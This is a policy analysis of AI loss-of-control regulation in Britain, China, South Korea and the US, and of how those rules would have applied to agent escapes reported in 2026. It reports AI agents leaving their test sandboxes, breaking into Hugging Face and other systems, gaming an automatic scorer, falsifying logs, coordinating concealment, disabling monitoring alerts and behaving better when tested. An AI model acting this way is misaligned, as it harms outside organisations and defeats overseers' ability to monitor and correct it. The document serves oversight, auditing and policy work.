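British officials have no legal right to examine a frontier model, and none of the main international agreements gives anyone outside a company that right. Chinese officials have the power to inspect services offered to the public, and South Korean officials may carry out inspections if a breach is suspected. Most official texts that discuss loss of control in these countries name the risk and recommend precautions without creating a duty.

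### Britain tests by invitation

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but has no statutory power over the companies that make them. Like METR at Anthropic, it sees only what a developer agrees to show it. A developer could refuse access, or end the arrangement after an unfavourable result, without breaking any law.

According to a House of Lords transcript on Westminster Brief, the government describes this work as "onerous testing of frontier models against clear red lines", including autonomous self-replication and deception. The institute had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months. But the red lines have no legal effect, so if a model copied itself during a test, no British law would require its developer to withhold it.

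British ministers have avoided promising an AI law. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, declined in a written answer to give a timetable for an AI bill, and the next month he wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This means that a medical regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator deals with AI in banks. The approach works fairly well for ordinary malfunctions, but a model that escapes during its developer's tests has not yet reached a point of use.

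At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Some can demand information for purposes other than overseeing AI. For instance, the Information Commissioner can investigate how a developer handles personal data, but that is an indirect way to find out whether a model evades monitoring.

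The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. The next day, the MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's inquiry concerned human rights in general (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*), so a bill that followed its advice wouldn't necessarily let the institute demand access to an unreleased model.

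The government also wants private firms to check AI systems. The ministerial statement *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (UK Parliament, 2025) sets out plans to build a market for these checks, mainly to increase trust and economic growth. Without a law requiring the checks, AI companies can decide whether to buy them.

Under voluntary testing, a company that agrees to take part may share more than a reluctant one would if the law required it, and the number of tests suggests that several companies are willing. But companies can also refuse, and those that most need scrutiny have the strongest reasons to do so.

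### How China's framework describes loss of control

China's most detailed official account of the risk is its AI Safety Governance Framework. A standards committee known as TC260 leads the drafting, guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain that version 2.0, from September 2025, is not binding. They expect Chinese officials to turn it into binding standards quickly, so it may matter more than ordinary guidance.

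Version 2.0 describes a loss of control in which an AI system, after a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. An agent that left a test network because somebody had misconfigured its permissions would not fit this description.

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the research centre CISS at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of "loss of control" for AI. It proposes that control is lost if a system fails to operate according to human objectives, or if people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in what it does. The first condition is about as broad as the Hawley–Blumenthal definition in the US Senate, since almost any malfunction would meet it.

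Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote the glossary, also suggests borrowing from international law, which has two tests of whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it directly orders the particular acts. A company that gives an agent a goal and limits but lets it choose its own steps would have overall control of the agent but not effective control of each step. Overall control therefore looks like the more workable test, because a law that required effective control would treat most autonomous agents as out of control from the start.

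China's AI Safety Governance Framework recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and that developers build "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the framework also covers logging and returning to an earlier version of a model.

The document is advisory, so neither its English nor its Chinese version creates a legal duty to test for loss of control. In the English text that Tsinghua CISS quotes, developers "will be required to" test regularly for potential loss of control. The Chinese text beside it has no word for "required" and reads more like a recommendation.

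### Version 3.0 and the rules for agents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, notes in its preface that models have begun to improve themselves, and warns that the speed and direction of progress might outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

The Chinese advice, which is not binding, includes a more practical appendix on agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean opinion article in OhmyNews, compares it to personnel management. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs, and should get a person's approval for high-risk actions. When operators retire an agent, they should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. SB 53 is binding but contains nothing this specific about containment.

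Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), confirms that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. An expert quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster 央广网 in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a system where companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This resembles an outside audit, but an auditor would need some other legal authority to require one.

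China's separate May 2026 policy on agents identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes the policy as rules that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a guide for companies, classes it as a policy document, which carries less legal force than rules. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If officials finish it, Chinese developers could face binding containment duties before most American developers do.

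### The Chinese rules that already bind companies

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have applied since August 2023. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. British officials have no equivalent power over AI developers. But the Measures cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't apply to a model used only inside a company. They also require providers to report illegal content, which reflects Beijing's priorities. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules.

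An AI company that runs an online service must also follow China's general rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. For incidents above a set level of seriousness, most network operators must report within four hours and operators of critical infrastructure within one, compared with 15 days in California. The Chinese rules cover damage to networks, data or the services that depend on them, whatever the cause. If an agent crashed a large hospital's systems, the operator would probably have to report it within hours. If engineers caught the agent before it did any damage, there would probably be nothing to report, so China's rules also leave out near misses.

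In China, the right to inspect AI companies belongs mostly to state officials. Outlook India reports that China relies on security assessments and outside testing and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

### South Korea's duties for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Most of its rules depend on where people use AI, and OhmyNews counts ten "high-impact" fields, including health care, nuclear power and hiring. Article 32 instead applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. A decree sets that threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's.

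Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article doesn't mention loss of control, though a risk assessment that omitted it would be hard to defend.

The ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's premises if it suspects a breach, but the penalty is weak. A developer that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be 0.004 per cent of that revenue. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

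### The Seoul promise to stop

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

This promise is stronger than anything in the American state laws, but it is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so, as it could under SB 53.

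The signatories' record on publishing policies is fairly good. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, lists twelve developers with published policies, all of them signatories. The other eight signatories are not on the list, though some may have published documents that METR didn't count.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the contents of the frameworks against a set of criteria, and the results were poor. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get only 54 per cent. The median score was 20 per cent for risk governance and 17 per cent for analysing and evaluating risks. These scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, but 54 per cent is attainable, because some company had already adopted each of the practices that count towards it. The study also found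 that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

The promise is hard to enforce. Anthropic, one of the original signatories, dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, which is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul text because that text has no exception for competition. But no outside body is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds.

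Chinese companies have a parallel scheme of voluntary commitments. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reports that an industry group added the prevention of frontier AI risks to its commitments in July 2025. A state-linked research academy planned to follow up through disclosure and testing.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026 assesses evidence for governments and creates no duties. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled it, according to *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026).

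It defines loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that engineers bring back under control within an hour would not count. In February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the experts published their judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. The attack doesn't refute that judgement, because OpenAI regained control, but the judgement predates the models of late 2026 and may not apply to them.

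### The US–China incident channel

After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. In the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "Super Intelligence", while China's State Council refers to AI.

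The announcement gave no start date for the channel, and the governments have not specified which incidents would justify using it or what they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The governments planned another round of the dialogue by November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, and state laws cover few incidents that hurt no one, so the federal government might never learn that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese server.

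The two sides would also have to agree on a threshold for using the hotline. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. A still higher threshold might be easier to negotiate. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe partly by damage in the billions of dollars, and notes that this is consistent with both China's top tier of natural disaster and California's definition of catastrophic risk. But a hotline that opened only after a disaster on that scale would give little warning.

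Countries could also disagree about what counts as an AI risk. OhmyNews notes that China's framework lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a risk inherent in AI. American officials are unlikely to accept that their own trade policy is an AI safety problem.

### Who can insist on looking?

| Text or body | Status on 4 December 2026 | Treatment of loss of control | Outsiders' right to look |
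|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Operating, without statutory powers | Tests for self-replication and deception | None; developers choose to give access |
| China's framework, version 3.0 | Published, advisory | Names the risk and recommends controls | None from the framework itself |
| China's generative AI measures | In force | No specific duty | Officials can inspect public services |
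| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period for fines | Covered only by general risk duties | Ministry can inspect if it suspects a breach |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Companies must not proceed above their own thresholds | None |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Published, advisory | Defines and assesses the risk | None |
| US–China channel | Announced; no start date given | May cover such incidents | None |

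Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreign laboratories can test those models without permission or a right of access. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a secure test environment at Britain's institute, according to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*. But published weights don't reveal how a company trained a model or used it internally, and testers who download them can find a danger only once the weights are available to everyone.

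## Would the rules have caught the incidents of 2026?

No American law in force clearly required an AI company to report any of the year's main break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' computers. Most of California's reporting triggers depend on injury, and there are no known injuries from the break-ins. The EU's Code of Practice probably required a report of the worst case. The pending FRONTIER Act would probably have covered all the break-ins, because it counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

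### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the test environment to have no internet access. Agents escaped it anyway and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the incident back to May.

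| Date | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training and left one another messages in an internal software store | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator-level control of the store | On 27 June responders traced an alert to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that stopping them wasn't required. On 5 July responders found the full compromise and took the store offline |
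| 8 to 13 July | Got back onto the internet a day after the tests restarted, then compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agent was responsible |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started an investigation, which led OpenAI to Hugging Face the next day. It went public on 21 July |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other online services, according to OpenAI (2026).

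OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to the two organisations, the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they altered records of their own actions for the same reason (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The effort was pointless because, as OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to beat.

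The intrusion was large but did little damage. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on how AI companies disclose incidents, Hugging Face found that the agents destroyed nothing and touched no customer data except five datasets connected with the test.

OpenAI and California give different accounts of who discovered the attack. OpenAI announced in July that its security team had found the unusual activity internally. In its November *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the timeline in the technical report, OpenAI's own alert started the investigation, but the company had to compare evidence with Hugging Face to establish that its agents were the intruders,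 which it did a week after the attack had ended.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 past test runs for cases in which its models had reached the internet. It found three break-ins, the earliest from April, and published an account on 30 July. *The Courtesy Regime* explains that an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. The models' instructions described the test environments as isolated, but the environments were connected to the internet.

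In one case, the invented name of a target matched a real web address. Over four runs, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a research model broke into a machine, identified it as real, and stopped.

Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the breaches, and Anthropic still hadn't managed to reach one of them when it published. The company describes the breaches as operational failures because no model deliberately tried to escape. That reasonably describes the cause, but it makes little difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

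### Government websites, Meta and Gemini

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One site was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI didn't report the access to the government until September. That month, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

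The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Meta's models also gained access to outside organisations' live systems. The contractor Irregular ran the tests in that case and in a similar one involving Google's Gemini.

### Was a report due?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the three state laws to the Hugging Face attack soon after OpenAI's announcement. It concluded that the attack arguably didn't have to be reported, because three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

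The table assumes that every model was above the relevant computing threshold and that nobody was injured. It gives the word in each text that decides the answer. "Published" marks a reading by Arnold and Llerena or by Snow, and "own" marks the author's reading of the wording.

| Incident | SB 53, in force | RAISE and SB 315, as if in force | EU Code, for signatories | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
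|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably not: "injury". "Deceptive" leaves room for argument (published) | Same (published) | Probably: "serious" cybersecurity breach (own) | Yes: "loss of control" (own) |
| OpenAI and the Australian sites | No: "injury" (own) | No: "injury" (own) | Unclear: "serious" (own) | Probably: "loss of control" (own) |
| Anthropic's three breaches | No: "injury" (own) | No: "injury" (own) | Probably for the first two: "serious" (own) | Probably: "loss of control" (own) |
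| Meta and Gemini | No: "injury" (own) | No: "injury" (own) | Meta hasn't signed; unclear for Google: "serious" (own) | Probably: "loss of control" (own) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* supports the SB 53 column. It reports that none of the breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered the law.

California's legislators created much of this gap deliberately. While considering SB 53, they narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The wider definition that New York discarded would have fit the 2026 incidents better.

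### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception trigger is the only part of SB 53 that could have applied to the attack. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of its conditions, partly because public reports in July didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A month later METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with logs to hide what they did, and that one agent often coordinated the concealment.

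This makes the case for a report considerably stronger than it looked in July. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which marks answers, and that the law is about safety controls and monitoring. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't help the company, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking.

The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the attack fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, and evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Those statements are hard to reconcile with a claim that the risk hadn't materially increased. On the evidence available by late August, a report was arguably due after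 all, although Snow's statement suggests that California wouldn't have pursued OpenAI for failing to file one.

OpenAI had switched off the software that normally blocks hacking, but the limits on internet access were still in place, and the agents got round them. *The Courtesy Regime* is therefore only partly right to argue that the company had switched off its controls and so the agents hadn't evaded them.

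A less famous discovery may fit the deception trigger better. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for tests wouldn't apply, and the deception would clearly have been aimed at monitoring. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether catastrophic risk had increased.

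OpenAI now wants California to require companies to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would have applied to the tests behind most of these incidents, but the wording Engadget quotes doesn't mention reporting what the monitoring finds.

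### When would the deadlines have fallen?

If OpenAI first had reason to believe on 20 July that it had lost control, its 72-hour deadline under the FRONTIER Act would have fallen on 23 July, two days after it publicly disclosed the incident.

A regulator could argue for a much earlier date. On 5 July OpenAI's responders already knew that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. If the deadline ran from then, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet and three days before they compromised Hugging Face. If it ran from the team's observations in late May, the report would have been due around the end of that month.

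An early report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, and people who don't recognise a loss of control won't report one. Still, having to decide whether an event was reportable might have led somebody to connect the May and July observations.

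The meaning of "loss of control" matters more in the Anthropic cases. The models followed their instructions, so a company could say that it had only lost track of where they were working. But nobody can correct a break-in without knowing about it, and that inability fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control". The bill probably wouldn't have revealed the April breach any sooner, because the deadline would have started only when Anthropic examined its logs. Contractors complicate this further, since the firm running a test may learn of an escape well before the developer does.

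OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU Code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the attack. *The Courtesy Regime* concludes that the AI Act itself probably didn't require a report, because the attack harmed nobody's health or rights and caused no irreversible disruption. That argument doesn't cover the Code's separate category for cybersecurity breaches. It isn't certain that the Code applied, because the Act may not cover models used only inside a company, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

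### Did any law compel disclosure?

*The Courtesy Regime* says of OpenAI and Hugging Face, "Nothing required either company to say a word." This is nearly true of public disclosure, but too strong if it includes confidential reports to governments, because the EU Code probably called for one. SB 53 also required OpenAI to send Cal OES a summary if it reassessed its catastrophic risk from internal use after the attack, though the law doesn't say the summary has to describe the attack.

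Data-breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that was breached. In the United States, whoever holds people's personal information generally has to tell them when an intruder takes it. EU law gives organisations that control personal data 72 hours to notify a regulator. In this case the duty would have fallen on Hugging Face, but the agents seem to have taken mainly technical data. These laws also depend on the breached organisation knowing about the intrusion, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases didn't.

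US securities rules require public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were all private, so the rules did not apply to them. Meta and Google's parent are public, but a model breaking into somebody else's network would rarely be material to companies of that size.

Computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access but doesn't generally require the intruder to report it. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to intentional access. Prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI's engineers intended their agents to attack Hugging Face, since the engineers had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

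OpenAI's disclosure was mostly voluntary under the law, but criminal law probably still made silence riskier. Hugging Face had referred the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to *Thinking Outside the Box*, a newsletter article on the policy response. If OpenAI had then destroyed the logs or lied to federal investigators, that could have been a crime. Hugging Face's evidence already included the address of an OpenAI server, so investigators might well have identified the company without its help.

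### Investigations and California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena about a wider set of cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

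In the lawsuit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Neither claim is an action to enforce SB 53. California courts can treat a breach of another law as an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so rules on unauthorised computer access could matter in this civil case even if nobody is prosecuted.

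The lawsuit also revealed that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, IBTimes UK reports. The reporting rules had not revealed this. The count is OpenAI's own, and most of the incidents may have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But they show that counting only incidents with injuries would reveal little.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000. If it instead counted each person misled as a violation, the total would be much larger. The request for an injunction probably matters more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 gives officials no comparable power to set testing conditions.

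Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the office. It also says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The other incidents support OpenAI's objection to some extent, though none that companies have described involved hundreds of agents working together.

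Other inquiries are at an earlier stage:

- The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the dangers that AI laboratories' technology may pose to consumers. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, describes it as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents.
- Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, have asked OpenAI for information about the attack.
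- Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Members of Congress had by then demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

None of these investigations is known to have produced a fine or a court ruling by 4 December.

### What the companies paused

After the outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline, tightened access, and restarted its cyber evaluations two days later. After connecting its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym altogether and began shutting down the models involved. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work using that family of research models. Six days later they found another version still running and shut it down.

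OpenAI took nine days to find every version of these models, even though it wanted to stop them and controlled the computers they ran on. That delay is relevant to the proposed shutdown laws.

OpenAI also delayed its frontier training runs, and in September it paused training of its latest models after disclosing the agents' activity on US government websites. In November, Anthropic paused the release of new advanced models. No American regulator ordered any of these pauses.

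### What voluntary disclosure achieved and left out

The voluntary reports contained far more than SB 53 would have required. OpenAI published a 37-page account and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts for their 91-page study. OpenAI also reported the flaws its agents had found to the maker of the software store. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own logs, and Anthropic then warned organisations that hadn't known about the break-ins.

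But the companies also decided what to leave out. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents, although these would help outsiders judge how far the test encouraged the behaviour. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded to the warning signs. In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it from Reuters rather than from the company, according to Mission Local.

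Companies that disclose incidents can also look worse than companies that don't. *The Courtesy Regime* describes a British government evaluation, begun on 25 July, in which models took 19 unauthorised actions. Two involved OpenAI's models, and 17 involved another laboratory's. The public knows about them because OpenAI mentioned them while describing its own part, without naming the other laboratory. OpenAI therefore drew criticism that its competitor avoided, even though the competitor's models were involved in more of the actions.

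The suspicion that these disclosures also serve as advertising is partly right, because an account of a model breaking into a well-defended company shows customers how capable the model is. Anthropic's disclosure is harder to explain that way, since its models mostly got in through weak passwords and unprotected systems, and the account made the company's testing arrangements look careless.

The organisations that hadn't noticed the break-ins had the most to gain from disclosure, because they could then change their passwords and check for damage. Even if SB 53 had covered Anthropic's breaches, it would have required only a confidential report to California, not a warning to the victims. A duty to warn affected organisations promptly would place little burden on companies and would help even when nobody had been hurt. It would also avoid most of the argument about what "loss of control" means,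 since the company would only need to know that its model had entered someone else's system.

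## What can an auditor verify, and with what access?

An auditor can confirm that a developer has a safety framework, that its staff followed it, and that its models were secure on the day of a visit. Even with full access, auditors can't yet confirm with similar confidence that a model won't try to escape. Other claims fall between these in difficulty, and whether an auditor can verify them depends on having access only to documents or also to live systems and the model's internals.

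The table lists seven claims, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Claim | Evidence | Access | Confidence it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has a framework | The text, compared with the law's list of subjects | Documents | Near certainty |
| Staff followed it | Test records, approvals, staff accounts | Documents and interviews | High for specific promises, low for vague ones |
| Weights and test environments are secure as described | Live settings, lists of who has access, attempts to get in or out | Systems | High on the day of inspection |
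| The logs are complete | Comparison with separate records | Systems | Moderate; lower if an agent could alter the logs |
| The model can do a given thing | One repeatable demonstration | Model queries | Near certainty if it succeeds |
| The model cannot do it | Many failed attempts by skilled testers | Queries without safeguards, further training of the model, plenty of time | Moderate, and only for the methods tried |
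| The model will not try to do it | Behaviour in many settings, internal signals, training history | White-box access and training records | Low |

### Four claims about the company

The first four claims concern things that people wrote, did or configured. An auditor can compare these with a fixed standard, and a second auditor who repeats the work should get the same answer. Accountants and security auditors routinely do this kind of checking.

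Suppose a company's framework commits it to daily reviews of agents' logs in dozens of test environments. The auditor gets a list of every review due that year, picks 300 at random, and finds that staff completed all of them. If staff had skipped 1 per cent of the year's reviews, the chance that all 300 in the sample would be complete is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that staff skipped fewer than 1 per cent.

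An auditor could partly check two claims that OpenAI made in September 2026 this way. OpenAI said that it monitors the full record of what its Astra model does, including the model's written reasoning, and that it had introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Dated records would show whether the evaluation came before wider use, but it would be much harder to determine whether it would have stopped a dangerous model.

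Random sampling is likely to miss rare events. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching 141,006 test runs. Even if ten of those runs had involved a break-in, a random sample of 300 would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. An auditor looking for escapes therefore has to search all the logs and needs to know that they are complete.

Accountants check that records are complete by comparing ones that different people keep, such as a warehouse's delivery notes and its suppliers' invoices. An AI auditor could compare agents' logs with bills for computing time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, describes a similar check. The investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated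 that their transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

Agents also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The usual safeguard against employees who falsify accounts is to rely on records they can't reach. For agents, that means keeping a copy of the logs on a system they can't change.

### Three claims about the model

If a model breaks into a test server in three out of ten attempts, it can break into that server. Showing that a model can't do so is much harder, because it may fail for lack of ability or because the testers used poor instructions, weak software tools or too little time. Testers can narrow the possibilities by switching off the model's safeguards and training it further on similar tasks, but someone may later find a better method.

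The claim that a model won't try something is a prediction. An accountant can sample from a complete list of last year's transactions, but nobody has a list of the situations a model will meet next year. Three hundred tests without an escape attempt only put an upper limit on the likely rate of attempts in similar situations. A model might also behave better in tests because it can detect them. In a conversation for the legal site Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when they detected an official emissions test.

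Evaluators word their findings cautiously for this reason. In an entry dated 9 July 2026 on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research reports that it "did not find evidence" that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Two days later, agents began attacking Hugging Face, and METR attributes about 5 per cent of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack doesn't contradict Apollo's finding, which was about the model's risk of catastrophic scheming relative to other models. But anyone who read the finding as an assurance that the model wouldn't join a break-in would have been misled.

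### Does the test environment have a route to the internet?

The third claim in the table is the one that matters most for containment. Suppose a company states that a particular test environment has no route to the internet. An auditor could check this in six steps:

1. Pin down the claim. Which machines belong to the environment, and does an indirect connection through another company system count as a route? It should, because an agent could use it.
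2. Read the live network settings, instead of relying on a diagram, and list every system that the environment can contact.
3. Check what each of those systems can contact in turn. A server that supplies software packages may sit on the company's internal network but fetch new packages from outside.
4. Try to reach an outside server from inside the environment, by several methods. Make the same attempts from a machine that is supposed to be online, because a faulty test would also show no connection.
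5. Compare past traffic records with the list of test runs, to see whether anything got out earlier.
6. Find out who can change the settings, and whether the company records and approves each change.

If nothing turns up, the auditor can report that the listed methods found no route from these machines to the internet on 3 March. The next day, an engineer might open a connection to install software and forget to close it, or an agent might create a route by exploiting an unknown flaw. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company had tightened access and restarted its tests, so even a very recent inspection might have been falsely reassuring.

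The fourth step would probably have caught Anthropic's misconfigured tests, though only if the audit had covered the outside partner that set them up.

Because settings change, companies can repeat the fourth step automatically before every test and cancel the test if anything gets through. The yearly auditor would then confirm that this check ran each time and that staff acted on failures, which is ordinary audit work. These checks still wouldn't reveal an unknown flaw.

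### What METR could and couldn't see

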